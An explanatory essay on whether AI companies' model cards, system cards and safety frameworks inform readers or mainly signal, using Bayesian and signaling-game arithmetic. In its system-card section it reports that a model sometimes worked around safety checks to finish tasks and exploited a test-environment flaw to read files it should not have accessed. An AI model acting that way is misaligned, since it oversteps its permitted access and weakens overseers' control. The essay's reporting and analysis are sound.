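# Do AI safety disclosures inform or mainly signal? How model cards, system cards and safety frameworks are measured

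## What do AI developers publish about safety, and why is its value disputed?

Companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, publish documents about the risks of their models and their efforts to limit those risks. The shortest kind is the model card, a page or two on what a model is for and how well it performs. A system card is a longer report on the safety tests behind a major release. A safety framework is a company's policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Laws in California and the European Union now require some of these disclosures.

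Companies write nearly all of this material about themselves. Some readers treat it as the best available account of how a developer handles danger, while others treat it as public relations. Researchers have tried to bring evidence to this dispute by scoring the documents on how much they cover and how precise they are, but it is unclear whether a high score means a safer company.

### From model cards to legal duties

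The model card came first. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, written mostly at Google and presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) criticized developers for releasing models with almost no account of where the models fail. One of their examples was face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that products already in use made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

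Mitchell and colleagues proposed a card with nine sections. The first two identify the model and explain what it is for. The next five cover the factors that might affect performance, the performance measures, the test data, the training data and the results. The last two cover ethical questions, and warnings and advice. The most important section, "factors", names the groups and conditions across which performance might vary. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results for women and for older people, say, and also for older women, because a good average can hide a bad result for a small group. They left developers plenty of discretion, accepting that training data "may not be possible to provide in practice" and not asking companies to reveal proprietary techniques.

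A card of that size suits a smile detector, one of the two worked examples, better than it suits a chatbot, which has no single intended use and consists of a model plus filters, instructions and usage rules. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and such reports have since become a regular part of major releases.

Safety frameworks deal with models that may not exist yet. A company picks abilities that would be dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then states what it will do when tests show a model at or near the threshold: protect the model against theft, restrict access, or stop. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety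 framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025. The Seoul text asked companies to define the risks they would find intolerable, but it did not settle what any threshold would mean in practice, as Samadi (2026) points out in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*.

Legal duties came last. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers. In response, OpenAI wrote a Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover all its current models. According to Samadi, its policy requires one every three to six months. Because a system card mostly explains what the new model changes,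 a reader who wants to understand one release may also need the framework that sets the thresholds and the latest risk report.

### Inside a system card

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair runs to more than 200 pages and reports tests in seven areas.

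| Part | Anthropic's main claims |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | The model may be able to help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It cannot stand in for the rare experts whom a novel weapon would require, and it is not close to replacing Anthropic's own researchers. |
| Cyber | Its hacking abilities are the strongest of any model Anthropic has released. The company found no critical-severity way around Fable 5.1's safeguards. |
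| Safeguards and harmlessness | It gives undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. |
| Agentic safety | It refuses malicious coding and computer tasks about as often as recent Claude models. A test of covert influence campaigns was inconclusive. |
| Alignment | Its behavior is slightly worse overall than that of Claude Opus 5 and better than that of Mythos 5. In rare cases it worked around safety checks to finish a user's task. |
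| Model welfare | Its apparent welfare is broadly similar to that of earlier models. |
| Capabilities | It beats Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on most tests and sets records on several outside benchmarks. |

Anthropic also reports unfavorable findings in the card. It has raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", and an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have accessed. But about forty pages cover the kind of capability results that help sell a model, so the card serves both customers and safety readers.

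Anthropic wrote the card and ran most of the tests in-house. The biology section describes how experts in biological and chemical defense developed attack scenarios with the model's help and rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insight that few experts could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as equal to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic also ran automated tests, several of them built with outside firms. It conceded that one of these may reveal little about whether a design would work biologically, and it plans to retire that test. Outsiders can follow the reasoning, but Anthropic's own staff weighed all the results and judged, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of the higher weapons threshold.

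METR has described what its external testing involved for two later Anthropic models. For Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement and had ten business days of access for its capability tests, which used five tasks. METR drafted the summary in the system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR said that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and that its summary did not assess the model's alignment.

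Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that external testing produced findings consistent with its conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research. Its launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), names METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators who tested the model before release. Both statements are compatible with METR's account, but a customer who read only the launch page could easily imagine a broader check than the one METR performed. For Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, METR (2026) again reported that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic had a chance to edit. It referred readers who wanted a fuller picture to a separate assessment, for which it had seen much more internal information.

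### Who reads these documents

Mitchell and colleagues wrote mainly for people choosing or building on a model, such as a software developer designing a product around its predictions or an organization deciding whether to adopt it. They also hoped that people affected by a model, such as a rejected job applicant, could use a card to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that the format suits practitioners and regulators better than those affected people. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of some 32,000 cards on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which suggests that users respond to cards but doesn't show that they read the part about risks.

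The later documents have drawn other readers with more at stake in the company itself. A regulator might compare a published framework with a release to decide whether to open an investigation. An investor might look for signs of a coming lawsuit or forced withdrawal when valuing the shares. An employee can compare what happened inside the company with what it promised publicly, then decide whether to report a breach or resign. Anthropic's policy provides an anonymous channel for such reports. A rival can decide whether to copy a safeguard, or whether to hurry its own release because a competitor's model looks strong.

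These people need different information from the same documents. A business that lets a model browse the web can use the results of a test for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page hijack the model. A regulator gets little from those results and more from a commitment specific enough to show whether the company has broken it.

### The dispute

Developers argue that their disclosures let outsiders examine what they previously could not see. Mitchell and colleagues presented model cards as a way to increase transparency, and Anthropic's framework commits the company to testing its models against catastrophic-risk thresholds and publishing the findings. Samadi argues more cautiously that a system card summarizes a long internal process and leaves out much of the evidence. But once a company has published its procedure, Samadi argues, readers can ask which capability report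 and safeguards review supported a release, and who approved it.

Some readers do question what developers publish. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog review of Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the card section by section and, in one heading, complains of gaslighting about the risk of automated research. Whether or not Anthropic has a good answer, publishing the card made this objection possible.

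Criticism of companies' ethical claims predates most of these documents. In 2018 Ben Wagner argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* that talk of ethics was becoming an easy substitute for binding rules. In 2019 the philosopher Luciano Floridi listed "ethics bluewashing" as one way digital ethics goes wrong, meaning misleading claims or superficial measures that make an organization look more ethical than it is. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) draws on Elettra Bietti and other critics to describe ethics-washing as the use of ethics as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint". On this account, a company publishes its principles on a values page, but product plans, release dates and partnerships determine what it does.

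Wilfley and colleagues also found that only 16 of 424 articles on OpenAI's website up to July 2025 contained "ethics" or a related form, whereas "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of those used the word "ethics" in the body. These counts show that OpenAI now writes publicly about safety and risk far more than about ethics, but not whether its safety work constrains its decisions, since a company could drop the word "ethics" and still behave well.

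The accusation now has a name, "safetywashing", modeled on "greenwashing", the term for when companies advertise environmental virtues they lack. Adam Scholl used it as the title of a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues used the word more narrowly, for passing off gains in a model's general ability as gains in safety.

Critics of the industry often cite Bietti, but she also warned them against dismissing ethics altogether because companies abuse moral language. In her 2020 essay, *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, she called this dismissal "ethics bashing" and argued that moral reasoning has value even when companies misuse it. Saying that a company ought to do better is itself an ethical claim. Similarly, safety frameworks are not all empty just because a careless company could publish one. Anyone who calls a framework empty has to look at what that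 particular company wrote and did.

### Completeness and specificity

Researchers who examine the wording of these documents mostly measure completeness and specificity. Completeness is the share of items on a fixed list that a document addresses. Specificity is how precisely a statement sets out who will do what, when and at what threshold, so that an outsider could check whether it is false.

Two commitments quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* differ in how easily someone could show that the company had broken them. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, wrote in its framework that an AI able to facilitate biological threats would call for "strict, proactive measures". It would be hard to show that G42 had broken this commitment, because almost anything might count as a strict measure. Meta wrote that if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company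 cannot mitigate the risk, "we will stop development". Someone who learned that Meta had continued developing such a model could say that it had broken its commitment.

Both sentences would earn the mark on a checklist item for describing the company's response to dangerous capabilities, so a completeness score would not distinguish them on that item. A measure of specificity would, although specificity is a matter of degree. Meta's sentence does not specify who makes the assessment or what counts as mitigation. G42 is more exact elsewhere in its framework, where it describes the biological threat as, among other things, a model that enables someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon. xAI relies on numerical thresholds more than most developers, but it introduced them as thresholds it "may utilize", which does not commit it to much.

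An outsider who lacks the evidence may be unable to check even an exact statement. In *Both Columns, One Vendor*, Maier (2026) calls the Opus 5.5 launch page clear and specific, with plenty of numbers and a fair comparison to Anthropic's own previous model, but objects that nobody outside the company can check the answer it gives.

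## What makes a disclosure informative?

A disclosure can be considered informative if it should change what a rational reader believes, and it should do so only if careful and careless companies are not equally likely to publish it. This definition doesn't depend on length or detail. A careless company could publish a vague promise that nobody could catch it breaking, or an exact figure that nobody can check.

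"Careful" is shorthand for whatever the reader wants to know about a company, such as whether it would delay a profitable release because of a bad test result. Two kinds of company are enough to show the reasoning, although real companies vary more. For example, one that guards well against biological misuse may be lax about theft.

### How much a document should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader thinks a company is as likely to be careful as careless, and suppose that 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones would publish a system card. Out of 200 companies, 100 of each kind, 185 would publish a card, and 95 of those would be careful. A reader who sees a card should raise the probability that the company is careful from 50% to 51%. If instead 60% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones would publish a card, 70 companies would publish, 60 of them careful, and the probability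 would rise to 86%.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. Let p be the probability the reader starts with, a the share of careful companies that would publish the document, and b the share of careless ones. After seeing the document, the reader should believe:

probability that the company is careful = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The document contributes only the ratio of a to b, which is about 1.06 in the first example and 6 in the second. Where readers end up also depends on what they believed beforehand. With a ratio of 6, someone who began at 10% ends at 40%, and someone who began at 90% ends at 98%. Two people can both learn from a document and still disagree about the company, so the long dispute over safety disclosures doesn't by itself prove that the disclosures are uninformative.

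Information theorists measure the average gain in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Averaged over companies that publish and companies that don't, the system card in the first example gives the reader about 0.007 bits, less than a hundredth of what it would take to settle the question. In the second example it gives about 0.21 bits. (In the first example a missing card would be stronger evidence than a published one, since it would lower the probability to 33%, but few companies would leave it out.)

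The same arithmetic applies to the parts of a document. Suppose a checklist has ten items, and 95% of careful companies and 90% of careless ones would cover each item. A document that covers all ten gets a completeness score of ten out of ten, however the company decided what to include. If companies decide about each item separately, full coverage raises the probability that the company is careful to 63%. If one decision settles all ten, such as having somebody fill in the standard template, the probability stays at 51%.

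These percentages are illustrative, because nobody has a list of careful and careless companies from which to calculate the real ones. Economists have a theory of when the two shares will differ, based on what each kind of sender stands to gain. They say that senders "pool" when both kinds send a message equally often. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) point out in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* that such a message is useless to the receiver.

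### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that takes no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses a hiring example to show that such a statement can still inform. An employer must give a worker named Sally either a demanding job or an easy one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be miserable in a job that didn't suit her ability, she will tell the truth, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim to be able either way, and the employer learns nothing.

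Most safety claims, such as reassurances about how a company handles dangerous abilities, don't by themselves give a regulator good reason to believe them, because any company would like to seem careful. Some statements in a model card are more credible because the company benefits when the reader knows the truth. For example, a company that sells a model to a hospital gains little if the hospital uses it for a task at which it fails, since that would bring complaints and perhaps a canceled contract. The hospital therefore has good reason to believe a warning that the model is unsuitable for reading X-rays, even though the warning took no effort to write.

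Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the case between these extremes, where the sender wants to exaggerate somewhat. They found that the sender in effect reports only a range that contains the truth. Suppose a model's reliability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the company knows it. The company wants customers to think the model's reliability is 0.1 higher than it is, but no more, because customers who trust the model far too much will have accidents. Customers can't trust an exact figure, because the company would inflate it slightly.

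Customers can still believe a company that chooses between two words. Suppose "basic" means below 0.3 and "strong" means above it. Customers will guess the middle of each range, which is 0.15 for "basic" and 0.65 for "strong". A company whose model is at 0.2 would like them to guess 0.3. "Basic" puts their guess 0.15 below that and "strong" puts it 0.35 above, so the company chooses "basic", which is true. With more than two words, some companies would gain by picking the wrong one, so customers could no longer trust the scale. If the company wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, customers couldn't trust even two words.

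An exact figure is more informative than a rough category only if somebody can check it, so readers should treat a figure that nobody can check as a rough category.

Readers can also ignore cheap talk altogether. Farrell and Rabin note that this is always consistent with rationality, since a speaker whom everyone ignores has no reason to say anything meaningful. But they think ignoring the speaker is absurd when people share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that people usually start from the literal meaning and then ask themselves, "Why would she want me to think that?"

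Evidence from real markets suggests that statements can inform even when they cost nothing to make. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of online bargaining interactions and found that items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8% to 12% lower than others but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. A round price is free to post, but it informs buyers because only a seller in a hurry wants to trade lower offers for a better chance of selling. By contrast, a company rarely loses anything when people believe its claim to be careful about safety.

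### Costly signals

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence described another way to be credible. Employers in his model can't observe ability, but they can observe education. If education is harder for less able people to get, it can be a reliable sign of ability even when it teaches nothing useful.

For a signal to work, the reward for convincing the audience must be more than the signal costs a sender who has the quality and less than it costs one who lacks it. Suppose that giving outside testers full access to a model costs a careful company $10 million in staff time and delay. It costs a careless company $60 million, because the testers will find problems that it must then fix or explain. If a reputation for care brings in $30 million of extra sales, the careful company gains $20 million by inviting the testers and the careless company would lose $30 million, so only the careful company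 invites them.

If the reputation becomes worth $100 million, both companies invite the testers, and the invitation no longer distinguishes them. The same happens if the careless company cuts its own cost below $30 million, for instance by choosing lenient testers or limiting what they can see.

A system card is a costly signal only if producing it is harder for a company that neglected the work it describes. If a 200-page card would cost any company $5 million to produce, publishing one shows that the company could afford it but doesn't show that it did the work.

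A signal in the economist's sense can be very informative, so asking whether disclosures "inform or signal" is misleading if "signal" has that meaning. Critics who accuse companies of signaling mean that a disclosure improves a company's standing even though a careless company could publish it as easily as a careful one. This kind of disclosure, a reputational signal, is the proper opposite of an informative one.

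### Applying the theory to AI companies

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied these ideas to the claims of AI developers. She uses "beneficence signaling" to mean any way developers convey that their technology and the way they build it are good for society. Examples include ethics principles, press releases, agreements to outside audits, scores on fairness tests and the things a company conspicuously leaves out.

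Her main concern is fakeability, or how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a weak gazelle can't easily copy the leap. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colors, but harmless frogs can have them too. A bare statement of ethical commitment is more like the frog's color, because it is easier to fake. Rosenstock treats cost and difficulty of faking as two views of the same thing, since either can keep imitators away.

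A signal also needs uptake, meaning that people must adopt it and understand it as intended. This creates a dilemma, because a signal that is easy to send need not change how a company behaves, while a demanding one may put the company at a disadvantage against competitors. Once people reward a signal, companies also look for ways to get the reward without doing what the signal is supposed to show. Rosenstock compares this to student essays, which teachers took as evidence of learning until students could get one by pasting the question into ChatGPT. A company could similarly have a language model draft a complete and fluent system card.

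The audience matters too, because two readers can draw different conclusions from the same disclosure. Rosenstock also separates the people who write a statement from the company that issues it. The people who write a set of principles may be sincere, but the principles may still be useless as a guide to corporate behavior if nothing inside the company or its market makes it follow them. This distinction explains how safety staff can be sincere and outside critics right at the same time, though her paper is conceptual and doesn't test any of these claims on actual disclosures.

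*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on international relations to examine how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI credible. It uses four types of costly signal from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Quek sorted signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next.

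| Type | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender can recover some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

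The table shows how a signal can burden the company that sends it, but not whether it would burden a careless company more. A rich company could build a large testing facility and ignore the results. A public commitment constrains a company only if somebody would notice a breach and penalize the company for it.

Quek also tested in experiments how credible people find each type. Sunk, tied-hands and installment costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, but reducible costs did so even when they were low. These results describe what audiences believe, and audiences can also believe a sender who is bluffing.

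CSET applied the scheme to OpenAI and Anthropic. Researchers who wanted to understand the risks of GPT-4 welcomed OpenAI's system card for it. CSET judged that the card did less to show OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the company's other actions overshadowed it, especially the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. Competitors had rushed to catch up with ChatGPT, and Google, for example, created a "green lane" to speed up product reviews. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. CSET classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost and argued that the delay made the company's safety commitments more credible.

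Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. Axios (2023) noted reports that the paper was one source of tension between the board and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman lost his job that November and regained it after employees protested.

Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude does seem to have hurt the company commercially. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying on a podcast that the delay lost the company the lead in consumer AI. But companies also hold products back because they are unfinished or too expensive to run, so a delay is weaker evidence of care than the commercial loss suggests.

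A more recent case is harder to interpret. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave the model only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. TPI Media Group reported that the announcement met with skepticism as well as alarm, since awe at Anthropic's technology is good for its business and would help a public share offering. If the publicity was worth more than the sales Anthropic gave up, a careless company would also have had reason to restrict the model. The restriction would then be poor evidence of care, even if Anthropic's reasons were sincere.

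### Five tests

The theory and these cases suggest five questions to ask about any disclosure, whether it is a whole safety framework or a single sentence.

A disclosure is more informative if a company that had done none of the safety work would find it hard to publish the same text. Such a company could easily write G42's promise of "strict, proactive measures". It could publish an outside team's account of breaking through its safeguards only by giving the team access or inventing the account. How hard a disclosure is to imitate can change as templates, consultants and language models make imitation easier.

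*Could anyone find it false?* Pawlick and colleagues added to the standard model a detector that sometimes raises an alarm when the sender lies. Suppose every company claims to have tested its safeguards thoroughly, so a reader learns nothing from the claim alone. The claim is true only of the careful companies, and an auditor raises an alarm about 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. If half the companies are careful, a company that gets through the audit without an alarm has an 82% chance of being careful. The information comes from the audit, but the auditor needs a definite claim to check. An employee or a researcher who repeats a test can also detect a false claim.

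Pawlick and colleagues also proved that detectors built to catch more lies encourage more honesty than detectors built to avoid false alarms. They were studying network security and assumed a sender who always wants to deceive, so the result applies only loosely to AI companies. Still, it gives some support to critics who would rather sometimes question a sound claim than accept a bad one.

The chance of exposure deters a company from making false statements only if exposure would harm it. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the economist Navin Kartik describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Most safety disclosures fall somewhere between. A 10% chance of losing $10 million is an expected cost of $1 million, which is small compared with a release worth $30 million.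 Enforced legal penalties can raise that cost, as can customers, investors and staff who are willing to leave.

But they may not be willing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking such a promise if the country seemed to benefit. Customers might also forgive a company that broke a safety promise in order to sell them a better model. Patell and Guest also warn that sums that look large today could seem trivial if AI brings enormous growth, which would weaken any fixed penalty.

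A test result is more informative if the company committed to reporting it before knowing what it was. For example, a company might have ten possible tests for a dangerous ability, with independent results. A safe model passes each test 90% of the time, and a dangerous model passes each one 30% of the time. If the company names one test in advance and the model passes, a reader who started from even odds should think it 75% likely that the model is safe. If the company runs all ten and picks one pass to report, the probability rises only to 51%, because even a dangerous model will pass at least one of the ten 97% of the time.

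The company tells the truth in both cases. Rosenstock observes that companies often stress a good result and omit poor ones on related measures, and that people regard this as ordinary business. A safety framework can limit this selective reporting because the company sets its thresholds before building the model, but not if the company rewrites a threshold when a model gets close to it.

*Does it predict what the company does later?* The reasoning about costs and checks gives reason to expect a link between disclosures and conduct, but confirming it requires comparing the later conduct of companies that made a promise with that of companies that didn't. If both groups tested for a danger equally often, the promise didn't help readers predict which companies would test, even if every company that made it kept it.

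A prediction can also go out of date because the people in charge change, and so do their aims. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. In standard models, the sender's character stays the same. The Next Web reported that Anthropic, which once held Claude back, revised its safety policy in early 2026 to commit only to matching its competitors' efforts.

Turning these questions into a score out of five would be a mistake. A careless company could have written the warning about X-rays just as easily as a careful one, but the hospital can still believe it because the company and the hospital want the same thing. The questions matter most when a company would like readers to believe a claim whether or not it is true.

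### Disclosures made for the sake of reputation

A company that publishes to improve its reputation may still publish something true and useful, as honest advertisers do. Motive is also a poor test of a disclosure because, as Rosenstock points out, nobody can detect intentions. Concern for reputation can make a promise more credible, because a company with a good reputation has more to lose by breaking it. A company that runs safety tests only for show may also find a real problem and fix it.

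How informative a disclosure is also depends on what the reader wants to learn. To a business worried about prompt injection, a correct figure is equally useful whether the company that published it is careful or careless. In CSET's account, researchers learned about GPT-4's risks from its system card, even though the card did little to establish the company's commitment to safety.

This defense works only as far as the reader can tell that the figure is correct. If the company ran the test itself, trusting the figure means trusting the company, and the reader must again ask whether the company is careful. Trust in the figure depends much less on the company's character if an outside laboratory did the measuring, using a method the laboratory had fixed in advance.

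A reputational signal does damage when readers trust it as much as an informative disclosure and treat a probability of 51% as though it were 86%. A regulator who makes this mistake may leave a careless company alone. If customers make it, a company that paid for thorough testing gains no advantage over a rival that only wrote about testing, and has less reason to pay for the tests next time.

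## What can a reader infer when a company publishes nothing?

If nearly every company publishes a system card, a missing card is stronger evidence about a company than a published one. Economists have studied this kind of inference since about 1980. They first concluded that a reader should assume silence means the worst possible result, but later found several reasons why a company with nothing terrible to hide might also stay silent.

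### Why silence could mean the worst

Suppose five companies run the same safety test and score 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each can publish its score or keep quiet, but none can publish a false one, and readers know that every company has a score. If nobody publishes, readers will assume each company has the average score, 60.

The company with a score of 100 does better by publishing. Readers then know that no silent company scored 100, so their estimate for the rest falls to 50, and the company with 80 publishes too. The estimate falls to 40, so the company with 60 publishes, and then to 30, so the company with 40 publishes. That leaves the company with 20, and readers can work out its score whether it publishes or not.

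Economists call this process unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version for a salesman who may leave facts out but may not lie, and credited Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. The salesman can be vague, but if he says that his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer might infer that it doesn't exceed the standard by much. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only what would hurt the sale, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman can do no better than disclose everything. If AI companies were in his position, they would publish without a law requiring it.

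The proof depends on the buyer being able to check the facts and, as Milgrom points out, the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of AI safety disclosures often can't check either. If nobody else can repeat a company's in-house test, the company could respond to a bad score by publishing a false good one instead of keeping quiet. It may also have run tests that nobody outside has heard of.

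Milgrom also studied a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer should assume that the unreported facts are no better than the weakest one reported. Readers can reasonably make the same assumption about a launch page that lists half a dozen test results.

### Costs and missing evidence

Unraveling stops early if disclosure is costly. Robert Verrecchia showed this in 1983, and Smith's Stanford lecture, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives a simple version. Suppose companies' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and publishing costs a company 0.15 on the same scale. A company publishes only if its quality minus that cost is higher than readers' estimate of the silent companies' quality.

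With these numbers, companies below 0.3 stay silent, and readers put them at 0.15, the midpoint between 0 and 0.3. A company at 0.25 would get 0.10 if it published, but it gets 0.15 by staying silent. Readers still treat silence as bad news, but they can no longer tell a mediocre company from a terrible one. If publishing cost 0.5 or more, no company would publish, and readers would learn nothing from silence.

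Disclosure may be expensive because the company has to produce and check the evidence. It may also harm the company if others use what it publishes, and Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* lists competitors, shareholders and employees among those who might. A company that has tested its model for hacking ability faces both problems, since it must remove the details that would help an attacker, and a competitor can still learn from the rest.

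A company may also be silent because it has no evidence. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. In the resulting model, some managers have nothing to disclose but can't prove that they have nothing, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

Take 1,000 companies with quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and suppose half of them have tested their models. Let T be the quality at which a tested company doesn't care whether it publishes. T must equal readers' estimate for the silent companies. These are the 500 untested companies, whose average quality is 0.5, and the 500T tested companies below T, whose average is T/2. So:

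T = (500 × 0.5 + 500T × T/2) / (500 + 500T)

This simplifies to T² + 2T − 1 = 0, which gives T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Of the 500 tested companies, 293 publish their results and 207 hide them. But 71% of all the companies that publish nothing have no results to hide, because they never ran the test. When a company publishes nothing, a reader should therefore lower the estimate from 0.5 to 0.41, not to zero.

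If 90% of companies had tested their models, the estimate would fall to 0.24. The more certain readers are that a company has run a test, the worse its silence looks. A small startup that gives away a model might well have no results, but a large developer can't plausibly claim to have none if it has promised in its safety framework to test whether each major model could help someone make biological weapons.

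In the model, chance determines whether a company tests, but real companies can choose not to. With these numbers, an average company gains by testing because it can publish a good result and withhold a bad one. Readers' average estimate is 0.59 for a company that has tested and 0.41 for one that hasn't. But a company has less reason to test if it expects to fail, or if the test costs more than the higher estimate is worth.

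Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and do so more often than either model can explain. Both models predict that companies publish good news and hide bad news. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or fear a lawsuit if they keep quiet. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior, which is hard to explain as an attempt to look as safe as possible. When a company regularly publishes results that embarrass it, its silence about some other test is weaker evidence of a hidden failure.

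### Warnings that help a rival

According to Smith, critics often object that Verrecchia's model assumes disclosure costs every company the same, whatever it has to disclose. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) drops this assumption for an AI laboratory that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model.

Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement helped defenders start fixing the flaws, but competitors also learned from it that Anthropic had a model that could find them. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

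In Ding's model, a laboratory is either advanced, meaning it has reached some technical milestone, or less advanced, and only the laboratory knows which. It may find hard evidence of a danger. If it publishes a warning, defenders act on it and the laboratory gains b. The cost of preparing the warning is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to C.

A rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. Proof of the danger makes rushing less attractive, because the rival would suffer in an accident too. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a warning also suggests that the laboratory is ahead and that catching up would be valuable. If the rival speeds up, a less advanced laboratory loses K_L, while an advanced one loses a larger amount, K_H, because it has a lead to protect.

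Let x be the probability that the rival speeds up after a warning. A laboratory publishes if its gain covers its costs, so the share of dangerous findings it reports is (b − Kx)/C, or zero if that is negative, where K is its loss if the rival speeds up. Suppose b = 1.4, C = 4, K_L = 1 and K_H = 2. Suppose also that, of every 1,000 dangerous findings, 600 come from advanced laboratories (q = 0.6) and 400 from less advanced ones, and that the rival wants to speed up only if it thinks the sender is at least 40% likely to be advanced (u = 0.4).

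| How often the rival speeds up after a warning | Advanced laboratories report | Less advanced laboratories report | Share of warnings from advanced laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 210 (35%) | 140 (35%) | 60% |
| Always | 0 | 40 (10%) | 0% |
| Half the time | 60 (10%) | 90 (22.5%) | 40% |

The behavior in the first two rows isn't stable. If the rival never sped up, 60% of warnings would come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would benefit from speeding up. If the rival always sped up, advanced laboratories would stop publishing warnings, so it would no longer benefit from speeding up. The share of warnings from advanced laboratories is exactly 40% only when the rival speeds up half the time, and at that share the rival does equally well whether or not it speeds up. Ding's general formula for how often the rival speeds up in this case is x = b/b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H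 − K_L)/(q − u). Here b† is 2.8 and x is 0.5.

Fear of the rival has cut the number of warnings from 350 to 150 per 1,000 findings of danger, and most of the missing warnings would have come from the laboratories that are furthest ahead. The public never hears about the other 850 findings. If one evaluation in five finds a danger, a reader who sees no warning should lower the probability of danger only from 20% to 17.5%.

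Paying laboratories to report can make their rival speed up more often. If a subsidy raises b from 1.4 to 1.96, laboratories publish 210 warnings instead of 150, and the rival speeds up after 70% of them instead of 50%, which is 147 times rather than 75. Advanced laboratories still send 40% of the warnings, so an analyst who studied only the published ones would see more warnings from the same mix of laboratories and miss the change in the rival's behavior.

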